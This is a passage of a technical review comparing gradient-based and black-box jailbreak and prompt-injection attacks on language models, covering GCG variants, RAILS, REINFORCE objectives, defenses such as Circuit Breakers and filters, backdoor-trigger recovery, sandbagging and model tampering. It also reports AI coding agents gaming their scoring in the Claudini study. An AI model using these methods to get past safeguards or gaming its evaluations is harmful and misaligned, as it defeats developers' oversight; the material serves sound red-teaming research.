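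When the attack on Vicuna 7B used the target itself as the local model, which amounts to white-box access, it produced 79% of the strings. With Vicuna 13B as the local model, it produced 39%. Suffixes prepared entirely on the 13B model, with no queries to the target, produced none. Using a closely related model thus helped considerably, but was much less effective than using the target itself.

Hayase and colleagues then removed the local model and the gradient. They first changed how GCG distributes its evaluations across the suffix. Their version tries one replacement at each position, then uses the remaining evaluations at the position where the loss fell most. With gradients, this version needed about half as many evaluations as the original GCG for the same success rate on Vicuna 7B. With random replacement tokens instead, it still outperformed the original by about 30%. By these figures,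 using the gradient saved roughly a third of the evaluations, less than choosing positions better did.

The starting prompt mattered more than either change when the researchers attacked a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GCQ succeeded on 86% of the strings, for at most 20 cents each, when it started from a prompt built around the target string, and 28% of the strings needed no search. It succeeded on 2 of 20 strings when it started from random text. The attack worked because OpenAI's interface then let customers work out the probability of any token they chose. OpenAI changed the interface in March 2024, which made the attack far more expensive.

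The shortlist of swaps can be approximate if the true loss decides which one to keep. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses this to avoid the backward pass at every step of GCG. It predicts the gradient from numbers the model has already computed while reading the prompt, and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged.

The random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues uses no shortlist, and its results varied with the prompt around the suffix. On Llama 3 8B, their handwritten template alone succeeded on none of 50 requests, but with random search it succeeded on all of them. On Gemma 7B, random search raised the success rate from 20% to 84%, and self-transfer from easier requests raised it to 100%. On R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues hardened against GCG, the template, random search and self-transfer together reached only 12%. A different handwritten prompt, which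 included an example of the unwanted behavior, reached 90% without random search and 100% with it.

These experiments show that score access was enough once the researchers had found a suitable prompt. They don't measure what the gradient would have added, because the GCG figures in the comparison came from other studies, which started GCG without the templates.

The same team also used random search to win a competition to find backdoors in five versions of Llama 2 7B. Each version had a secret phrase that switched off its refusals, and the vocabulary was too large for a plain random search. The researchers reasoned that training on the phrase would have shifted the embeddings of its tokens, so they compared the five models' embedding tables and looked for the tokens that differed most. This step, which required the weights but no gradients, cut 32,001 candidates to between 33 and 62 for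 four of the models and to 480 for the fifth. Random search over these tokens then gave the best total score, although gradients slightly improved the team's actual entry on some models.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test of what the gradient adds on harmful requests. Its method, RAILS, makes random token swaps, computes the loss from the model's scores and keeps the best candidate, without using a gradient or a handwritten template. The basic version of RAILS and GCG each had about 250,000 evaluations and a 20-token suffix. On Llama 2 7B, RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

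Giving up the gradient also had an advantage for transfer attacks. A gradient over tokens applies to one model's vocabulary, so GCG can easily combine models only if they share a vocabulary. RAILS works with the text itself, which each model splits into its own tokens. Suffixes developed on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded on 51% of requests to Gemini Pro, compared with 34% for those developed on Llama 2 and Vicuna alone.

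### The gap between the loss and a harmful reply

Even a perfect search can fail if it minimizes the wrong quantity. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B. GCG found a suffix that gave the target opening a probability of more than 60%, which is nearly ideal by the token-forcing loss, but the model wrote the opening and then continued harmlessly.

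They therefore replaced the fixed phrase with the expected score from a judge. The attacker draws several replies y₁ to y_K to the current prompt x, and the judge gives each a reward rᵢ between 0 and 1. The attacker can then estimate the gradient of the expected reward as

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄₋ᵢ) · ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

where r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other replies. The sum pushes the prompt toward replies that the judge rated above average and away from the rest. This technique, called REINFORCE, comes from reinforcement learning and requires no gradient through the judge. Since random replies to an early prompt are nearly all refusals, the researchers also include the usual target phrase, the model's most probable reply and, once the attack has produced one, a harmful reply.

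They ran GCG with each objective on 200 HarmBench requests and left most of its other settings alone.

| Target | GCG with the token-forcing loss | GCG with the REINFORCE objective |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

On a Llama 3 model with the Circuit Breakers defense, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%. It reached 50% when the attack started from harmful replies the researchers had already obtained from the undefended model, but that figure covers only the requests for which they had such replies. Much of GCG's earlier failure against this defense therefore came from its objective.

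The new objective uses more computation per step because the attack has to generate and judge replies, then score its candidates against them. On Llama 3 8B, it still outperformed ordinary GCG at most running times when GCG ran for up to 5,000 steps. A more serious concern is that some of the gain may come from fitting the mistakes of the HarmBench judge, which both guided the new attack and scored the final replies. Ordinary GCG didn't use the judge in its search. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in randomly chosen replies, but on Circuit Breakers they found that replies often degenerated into stuttering.

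On Llama 3 8B, they also tested separately how the objective shortlists swaps through the gradient and how it chooses the best swap on the shortlist. Random swaps were consistently worse than swaps from either gradient, so the gradient did help. But random swaps still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin when the new objective chose among them, and the gradient of the old loss also worked well when the new objective made the choice. Choosing which candidate to keep therefore had more effect than choosing which ones to try, and that choice requires only the probabilities of complete replies and a judge.

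The rest of RAILS supports the same conclusion. Its full version saves every candidate from the search, then takes the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 from different points in the search, generates a reply to each, and uses a judge to identify which ones worked. This raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 42% to 78% with a single final prompt, and to 80% when the attack could use several. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between the loss and real harm matters more than access to gradients. Their evidence supports this for Llama 2, but GCG didn't get the same final selection. Both searches had probably passed over working suffixes because they selected candidates by loss alone.

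### Claudini: AI agents that rewrite the attacks

The studies above improved gradient attacks one part at a time. *Claudini* (2026), from researchers at MATS, Imperial College London and several institutes in Tübingen, automated this work by giving Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, a library of 33 published attacks and their results. The agent's task was to improve the search procedure, not to write jailbreak prompts itself. It proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it on a computing cluster within a fixed FLOP budget, read the result and tried again.

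One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that decides whether a message breaks a safety policy. The attack had to find 30 tokens that made the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single message with a small compute budget. The researchers then tested them on 40 other messages about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each attack.

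The best published method, a refinement of GCG called I-GCG, succeeded on 48% of the 40 messages. The best algorithms from two runs of the agent succeeded on 75% and 80%. Those two figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers picked each run's best algorithm by its success on the same messages. Still, 80% is 32 messages, compared with 19 for I-GCG, and the second run had no access to the results of the first.

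In a second experiment, the agent had up to 10¹⁷ FLOPs to find 15 tokens that made a model write a meaningless target of 10 random tokens. The agent worked on three models in turn, and the researchers tested the results on new targets and on two other models. For comparison, they used Optuna, an automatic search program, to tune the settings of 25 published methods, with 100 trials each. The table gives average token-forcing losses, where lower is better.

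| Method | Uses the target's gradient | Five models | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent-written method (version 82) | Yes | 1.85 | 4.49 |
| I-GCG, tuned | Yes | 2.51 | 3.16 |
| GCG, tuned | Yes | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| GCG, standard settings | Yes | 4.43 | 4.15 |
| Random search, without its template | No | 12.33 | 9.82 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 | 11.11 |
| Best-of-N, adapted to lower the loss | No | 15.73 | 13.59 |

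Tuning alone reduced GCG's loss by about a quarter, which put it level with the best untuned method in the library. Many earlier comparisons ran GCG at its standard settings and so understated what it could do. The agent's advantage did not extend to Llama 2 7B, where its best method did slightly worse than GCG at standard settings and clearly worse than tuned GCG.

The methods without gradients did very badly. If the losses are averages per token, as they appear to be, RAILS and Best-of-N did worse than guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, which would score about 10.4. Yet RAILS had tied with GCG on harmful requests, and the budgets were similar, since 10¹⁷ FLOPs allow at most about 290,000 evaluations of 25 tokens on a model with 7 billion parameters.

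The difference probably comes from the target outputs. A chat model often begins a reply by agreeing to help, which means many suffixes can produce that opening and random changes have a good chance of finding one. It would almost never write ten random tokens, so suffixes that make it do so must be much rarer. If this explanation is right, the gradient becomes more valuable as the behavior becomes harder to elicit. Tests on easily jailbroken models would then understate its value, while tests with random tokens as the target would overstate it for most red-teaming.

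The researchers next tried the algorithms from the random-token experiment on prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model write the single word "Hacked" instead of following the user's request. On 50 requests, the best agent-written methods succeeded every time, while the best tuned baseline succeeded 82% of the time. The agents had developed their methods without using this task or this model, so they had found better ways to search in general.

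### Where the improvements came from

Most of the agent's progress came from combining parts of published attacks and adjusting their settings. On the safeguard model, its first run combined a method that averages the gradient over several steps with the direction-based scoring from *TAO-Attack*. In the random-token experiment, the best method was developed from ADC, an older attack that uses weighted mixtures of tokens instead of ranking single swaps. This lets ADC follow the gradient in small steps while gradually turning each mixture into one token. It avoids much of the error in GCG's linear estimate, though the search still has to end on real tokens.

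The agent's few new ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as returning to the best point so far and changing some tokens at random. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with the library of published attacks. It reached a loss of 0.12 on the development targets with all 33 methods, compared with 2.12 when it started from GCG alone with internet access. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, did about as well as Claude with the full library, while GLM-5.1 failed to match the best tuned baseline.

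The agents also exploited the scoring. Late in its first run on the safeguard model, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, search for lucky random seeds and start each run from the previous best answer. These changes lowered the loss on the development message but didn't help on new ones. GPT-5.5 put the 10 target tokens in the starting prompt, since they fit within the 15 input tokens. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison, and it did worse than the tuned baselines on prompt injection. Tests on separate cases showed that these gains were useless, and human evaluators who tune an attack on a benchmark need separate test cases too.

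### What this means for the ranking of white-box and black-box attacks

Rankings that used GCG to measure white-box access partly reflected the limits of an algorithm that could still be improved. Changing its objective doubled its success on Llama 3 8B, automatic tuning improved its search, and recombining parts of published methods improved the search further.

*Claudini* never compares white-box attacks with an attacker model, so it doesn't show that they now outperform black-box ones. Its baselines omit PAIR and TAP. They include Best-of-N, but in a version that searches for a lower loss instead of sampling replies until a judge accepts one. The researchers also removed jailbreak-specific parts of other methods, including random search's handwritten template and the judge in the REINFORCE version of GCG, which finished near the bottom of the table. They note that a low ranking there doesn't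 mean a method is weak at its intended task.

Both attack tests also suited the token-forcing loss unusually well, because the attacker knew in advance exactly what the model had to write, either a "safe" label or one fixed word, and the only goal was to make the model write it. The results therefore show that white-box search has become better at producing a specified output, but they do not address the gap between the loss and real harm.

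In the prompt-injection experiments of Hofer and colleagues, TAP beat GCG at making an agent carry out an action, such as a bank transfer. A better white-box algorithm might reverse that result, but making Meta-SecAlign write one word is too different a task to show whether it would. The white-box methods also benefited from an automated research effort that the black-box ones didn't get. An agent could rewrite TAP's search procedure in the same way, using only the target's replies and a program that checks whether the action took place.

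## Models defended against attack

Most of the models compared so far had only their developer's ordinary safety training. Developers can also add defenses specifically against attacks, such as extra training on attack prompts, protective instructions around the user's text, or a second model that screens inputs and replies. These defenses complicate the comparison between white-box and black-box attacks because they can prevent a gradient search from finding a failure that the model still has.

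### How a defense can stop a gradient search

A gradient search works best when the loss falls steadily as the prompt gets closer to one that succeeds. Some defenses change the model so that this no longer happens. The tester can still compute a gradient, but following it doesn't lead to a harmful reply. R2D2, for example, resisted GCG but not TAP.

A filter can cut off the gradient. In one such setup, a second model reads each finished reply and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful. The reply consists of discrete tokens, so the tester can't calculate how a slight change in the numbers that represent the prompt would affect the filter's input. The filter's verdict is also a yes or no, which stays the same under almost any slight change, so its slope is zero. A tester who has the filter's weights can still use the score behind the verdict to guide a search.

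Outsiders usually can't see the score a filter assigns to a query. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against misuse, return a single bit per query: flagged or not flagged. That doesn't give GCG, or the attacks that read token probabilities, the information they need. Red-teamers spent 3,700 hours on these filters and found one universal jailbreak, a method that reliably works on arbitrary harmful requests. An automated attack that failed against such a filter might have failed only because it lacked information.

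### The lesson from image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues called the problem "obfuscated gradients" and described three forms of it in defenses for image classifiers. A gradient is shattered when the defense includes a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. It is stochastic when the defense alters the picture at random, so each gradient reflects only one random draw. It vanishes or explodes when the defense runs the picture through a network many times, because the gradient is a product of many factors and can shrink toward zero or grow very large.

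For each form, they found a way to recover a usable gradient. They then attacked the seven defenses that had the problem, changing each picture no more than the defense's own paper allowed. Accuracy fell to zero on four of the classifiers, to 5% and 9% on two more, and to 55% on the last. The other two defenses they examined, which had both trained the classifier on attacks, did not have the problem and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

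Athalye and colleagues listed other warning signs besides a black-box attack beating a white-box one. For example, a single large step may work better than many small ones, random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack missed, or the attack may sometimes fail even when it can change the image without limit. Researchers began to treat a defense as sound if it showed none of the signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, so a defense that shows none of them may still be unsound.

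The signs are harder to interpret for language models. Changes to text have no natural measure of size, so testers can't use the tests that vary how much an image may change. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is also weaker evidence than it was for images, because output-only attacks beat GCG even on some models with no special defense. The comparison is more informative when the tester also has a similar model without the defense. R2D2 is a clear case because GCG had slightly outperformed TAP on Zephyr, the comparable model. IHO's lead over GCG on Circuit Breakers is similar evidence, though part of that lead came from GCG's objective.

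### Twelve defenses and the attacks chosen for them

The largest test of defended language models is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their methods to each one. The papers that introduced these defenses had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming.

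The reinforcement-learning attacker makes five attempts in each session and revises its prompt after every reply. It runs 32 sessions per test case, and training then updates its weights. The search attack keeps a pool of candidate prompts, has Gemini 2.5 Pro write new versions of the promising ones, and uses a critic model to score the results from 1 to 10. It makes at most 800 queries.

The table gives the results of the automated attacks. The search attack rates are for defenses on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

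| Defense | Approach | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Protective prompt | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Protective prompt | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Protective prompt | Gradient (GCG) | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
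| Meta-SecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Search | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Search | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 89% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

These figures can't be used to rank the attacks. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defense and tested the defenses on different benchmarks, so they didn't try any single attack on all 12 defenses. They also say the results are not meant for comparing defenses.

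RPO, which uses gradients to find a protective prompt, is the only defense on which two automated attacks were both tested. The two-point difference between them is too small to show that either attack is stronger. RPO is also an easy case for GCG because it adds text to the prompt without changing the model's weights, so the gradient still reaches the attacker's tokens. The attacks that succeeded against the protective prompts looked no different from those that work on undefended models. Nasr and colleagues did not run GCG on Circuit Breakers, where other researchers had found it nearly useless.

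The reinforcement-learning attacker also used more than the target's text. On RPO and Circuit Breakers, its reward combined a classifier's output with the probability that the target assigned to a chosen harmful text. On StruQ, the reward was only a probability of that kind. These are score-access results by the definitions used here. The search attack is closer to black-box testing, because Nasr and colleagues found probabilities unhelpful for it and relied on the target's written output. Against the filters, however, it also received the filter's confidence score.

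They nevertheless call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend searching in text directly, because the space of prompts is vast and discrete and a small change in wording can cause a large, unpredictable change in behavior. Their own single gradient test succeeded 96% of the time, so this advice draws on wider experience with these attacks. The advice is also about the algorithms of 2025. The gradient methods that AI agents later wrote in *Claudini* made Meta-SecAlign produce a fixed word on every request, although that is a simpler goal than the tool-using tasks on which the search attack reached 96%.

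The search attack's success depended as much on the underlying model as on the defense. Without any defense, it succeeded on 100% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% with GPT-5 Mini. Against the seven separate defenses it was tested on in the table, its success rate on GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, always below the 90% that the study reports for most defenses. A fixed attack template from the benchmark never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense, so a developer who tested only that template would have concluded that the model was safe and that every defense worked perfectly.

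Nasr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about training as the work on images did. Training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Training that keeps generating fresh attacks against the current model can make it robust, but only to the kind of attack it generates, as with R2D2.

### Human testers and automated attacks

The same study included a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, watched what the agent did, and tried again. They had no access to the model's internals or probabilities. For each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attack tried, at least one participant succeeded. The search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

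The two figures reflect very different amounts of effort. Hundreds of people could try each scenario, while the search attack had a single run of up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it a lot, because its results varied considerably from run to run. The search attack performed about as well as a skilled individual, though not as well as the whole group. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three succeeded on 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two.

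An earlier comparison found a much larger gap. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced red-teamers try to elicit 240 HarmBench behaviors through a chat window. Up to three people tried each behavior, for at most 30 minutes per person. The table compares their results with those of six automated attacks on four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The fourth column counts a behavior if any of the six attacks succeeded on it. The automated results for Cygnet, a closed model, come from its developers' own tests.

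| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Any automated attack | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

Human testers achieved attack success rates above 70% on three of the four defenses. On two of those three, every individual automated attack had stayed in single digits. On the third, DeRTa, the automated attacks together succeeded on most behaviors. GCG, which uses gradients, and PAIR, which does not, never differed by more than about five points, while human testers led the combined automated attacks by 20 to 65 points on the three open models. Gradient access therefore made little difference to the automated attacks compared with the vulnerabilities that both kinds missed.

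Much of the human advantage may have come from the format, since each automated attack sent a single prompt, while 92% of the successful human attempts took more than one turn of conversation. Li and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison between people and algorithms. Still, a low success rate for automated attacks, white-box or black-box, did not predict how well a defense would hold up against people. Cygnet had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, and Circuit Breakers had not, yet the human testers broke Cygnet more often.

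Automated attackers have since outperformed human testers on at least one such test. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) described an attacker model that learned by playing against defender models, using about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs. In a replica of an earlier prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not trained on those scenarios.

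That 13% isn't directly comparable to the 100% in the earlier contest, which counted a scenario as broken once any participant succeeded. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes its measure as an average success rate. It also reports that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human testers when it had to write one attack without trying it on the target, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from repeated access to the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

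GPT-Red sends queries to its target and revises its attack, without computing gradients through the target. It often sees the probabilities of the target's tokens, so it has score access for much of the time. OpenAI holds the weights of its own models and could also have used gradients. Wallace and colleagues call gradient-style searches complementary to their approach, but note that these often need white-box access, take many queries, and transfer poorly to new models and settings. Their choice reflects a developer's judgment about what is practical, but they didn't run a gradient-style search for comparison, so they didn't measure what gradients would have added.

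### Transfer to closed models

Testers outside the company can use gradients against a closed model only through transfer attacks, which are tuned on open models and reused on the closed one. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats transfer as a major vulnerability. It argues that anyone can carry out such attacks, whereas no black-box method can produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models. In tests, GCG suffixes have mostly transferred much less reliably than this argument requires.

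Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, optimized suffixes on the same groups of open models that Zou and colleagues had used and tried them on 13 open models. They measured what each suffix added:

ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

Transfer was inconsistent. The suffixes worked on some models that had learned to refuse by imitating examples, but on average they did not improve attacks on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, all of which had safety training based on preference learning. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B also failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4.

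Some of these suffixes did little even on the model they were optimized on. Those optimized on Llama 2 13B raised its attack success rate by only 4 points, far below the 30% that GCG reached on the same model in HarmBench. The gap is probably due in part to HarmBench allowing a new suffix for every behavior, while Meade and colleagues looked for one suffix that worked on 25 requests. They claim only that GCG rarely finds transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

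The direct attacks did reveal a difference that plain requests had not shown. A version of Llama 2 that Meade and colleagues had trained to imitate the official chat model gave harmful replies to just 0.2% of plain requests across five safety benchmarks, compared with none for the official model. But GCG found suffixes for the imitation-trained models in fewer steps, and those suffixes drew harmful replies more often. Gradient access therefore helped show how deep the safety training went. A black-box attack might have shown the same thing, but the study didn't include one.

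Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, trace much of the poor transfer to the token-forcing loss. Let t be the phrase that the loss demands and u the opening that the model would actually write once it complied. The loss then splits into three parts:

−log p(t | x) = −log p(u₁ … uₛ | x) − log p(uₛ₊₁ … uₖ | x, u₁ … uₛ) + log [ p(u | x) / p(t | x) ]

Only the first part matters for the attack, because it covers the few tokens that decide whether the model complies. The second penalizes harmless variation later in the opening, such as a different heading style. The third penalizes the model for complying in its own words. A suffix that satisfies all three is likely to be fitted to habits specific to one model.

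Yang and colleagues relaxed the last two requirements, ran the search on Llama 3 8B, and tested the resulting prompts on 200 HarmBench requests.

| Model tested | Usual objective | Relaxed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, used for the search | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
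| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average of the seven other models | 18.4% | 50.3% |

Most of the gain came from relaxing the third part of the loss. Relaxing it alone raised average transfer to 44.8%, while relaxing only the second part lowered it to 14.1%. Yang and colleagues relaxed the third part by stating the wanted opening in the prompt, where any model can read it as an instruction. Some of the improvement may come from that instruction rather than from a better gradient search. Even with the instruction, the attack failed on GPT-4 more than six times out of seven. A tester limited to transfer attacks would learn little from this result about what OpenAI could find by running the same search directly on GPT-4.

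*AnchorRep* (2026) found similar overfitting when it moved suffixes between requests instead of between models. GCG suffixes from failed searches, which ended with a high loss, worked on 71% of other requests, while those with a low loss worked on 46%. Zou and colleagues had seen transfer between models decline in the second half of a GCG run. In both cases, pushing the loss lower made the suffix more specific to the request or models used in the search.

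Attacks that people write seem to transfer better, especially when they have already succeeded against a robust model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran the contest that OpenAI later replicated, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which may inflate the transfer rates.

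GCG suffixes don't show this advantage. Meade and colleagues found no consistent transfer even from suffixes optimized on the best-protected open models. This may be because a person who gets past strong safety training has usually found an argument or disguise that also works on other models, while GCG can succeed through token combinations peculiar to one model. But attacks written in ordinary language don't always transfer. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine different defenders, it learned to look for weaknesses specific to each one, and attacks found on one often failed on the others.

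## Changing activations and weights to bound what a model might do

Nearly all the attacks compared so far produce a prompt that someone could type. A tester with access to the weights can also try model tampering, which means changing the model's embeddings, activations or weights and then asking a plain question. If a refused behavior or supposedly deleted knowledge comes back, the safety training had only suppressed it. A tester who sees only the model's text has no equivalent test.

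Its appeal comes from a limit on prompt testing. If s(x) measures the harm in the model's reply to prompt x, then

max s(x) over the prompts tried ≤ max s(x) over all prompts

A tester measures the left side and wants to know the right. Tampering might supply a figure that lies above both.

### Three places to intervene

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, attack a model's token embeddings. They freeze the weights and place extra vectors after the request, which need not match any real token. Each step moves the vectors by

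eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sign( ∇L(F(request, eₜ), y) )

where F is the model, y an agreeable opening, L the token-forcing loss and α the step size. This is the image attack PGD with the sign reversed, because the attacker wants a lower loss, and with no limit on distance. The attack got at least one reply without a refusal phrase for 99.4% to 100% of harmful requests on every model tested. Vectors optimized on half the requests also worked on nearly all the rest.

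A tester can instead change the activations at a hidden layer. Latent perturbation uses gradient descent to find what to add to them, usually within a size limit. Steering needs no search, because the tester computes a vector v directly as the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. Adding λv at every token position strengthens or weakens refusal, depending on the sign of λ.

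To fine-tune the model, the tester collects examples of the suppressed behavior and trains it on them for a few steps to make those replies more probable. This training adjusts either every weight or only a small set of added ones (LoRA). *Benign* fine-tuning uses harmless text instead, to test whether the suppression survives ordinary use. Pruning deletes the weights that matter least to the model's computation.

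### Recovering knowledge that a model had "unlearned"

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tampering attacks to prompt attacks on the same models. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, each meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge and leave everything else intact. They saved each method's model at eight stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

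Five attacks used the prompt: GCG, AutoPrompt, the gradient-free BEAST, a version of PAIR, and a handwritten prompt. Six tampered with the model: embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning, benign fine-tuning, and two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. Each attack had to work across all the questions, so that it could not succeed by forcing one particular answer. The table gives accuracy for the original model and the best version from four of the methods, with a separate score for conversation quality.

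| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Across all eight methods, the best prompt attack recovered 1 to 14 points, while tampering recovered 31 to 47 points on seven of them. The exception was TAR, which trains a model to withstand fine-tuning, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

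Fine-tuning on biology papers probably worked mainly by recovering knowledge the models still had, rather than by teaching them the answers afresh. A single training step on 64 passages of *non-hazardous* biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and one step can hardly teach that much.

The prompt attacks might have done better if run differently. GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, at most a tenth of its standard length, so some of the gap in the table reflects a short search. Che and colleagues also changed PAIR to produce one reusable suffix instead of a new prompt for each question. Tampering still needed far fewer forward passes. Che and colleagues count 1 to 16 for fine-tuning (though their listed settings include some runs of 25 and 50 steps), 600 for embedding perturbation and at least 5,120 for GCG.

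### Predicting prompt attacks and bounding them

Success with embedding perturbation, latent perturbation, pruning and benign fine-tuning tended to correlate with success for the best prompt attack, which made these kinds of tampering useful as predictors. Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a better upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. The stronger of its two versions matched or beat all five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

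The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations weakened, but pruning and benign fine-tuning still had some predictive value. All 65 models descend from one original, and most are successive stages of the same training runs, so these counts are weaker evidence than they appear.

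Che and colleagues also tried to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on models whose unlearning method had been left out of the fit. With four attacks as predictors, r rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering attacks could be among them. Tampering attacks didn't help to predict the *average* success of prompt attacks, perhaps because the prompt attacks were already highly correlated with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Tampering success on the multiple-choice questions was also a poor predictor of scores on a different task, the institute's own biology test.

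The bound failed in one of the jailbreaking experiments. On nine versions of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning beat the five prompt attacks on every model except one that its maker had trained to comply with everything. But it generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation.

Such failures can happen because fuller access guarantees an advantage only to the *best possible* attack. For example, every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, but gradient descent may not find embeddings that work as well as a good prompt. The term *upper bound* is therefore loose, because the estimate depends on how strong the tampering is.

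The first tests of Circuit Breakers, a defense that applies representation rerouting to harmful requests, used weak attacks that made it look much more robust than it was. Its developers reported that embedding attacks succeeded 15.7% and 9.6% of the time on their two models. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) changed the optimizer and the starting point, sampled several replies per attack, and reached 100% on both models.

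Steering can also miss hidden abilities if it is too weak. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studied models trained to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. Accuracy stayed low until one coordinate of the activations crossed a threshold, so steering that fell short of the threshold changed almost nothing. Setting the coordinate to the value it takes when the model performs honestly recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on eleven such models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

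### The case for white-box audits, tested

Much of this work follows from a 2024 argument by Casper and colleagues that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones, because they estimate a gradient through repeated queries or reuse a prompt found on an open model. This describes attacks on image models well but fits language models less well. An attacker model that invents a persuasive story isn't estimating a gradient, and in HarmBench, transferred TAP nearly matched the gradient-based GCG on open models.

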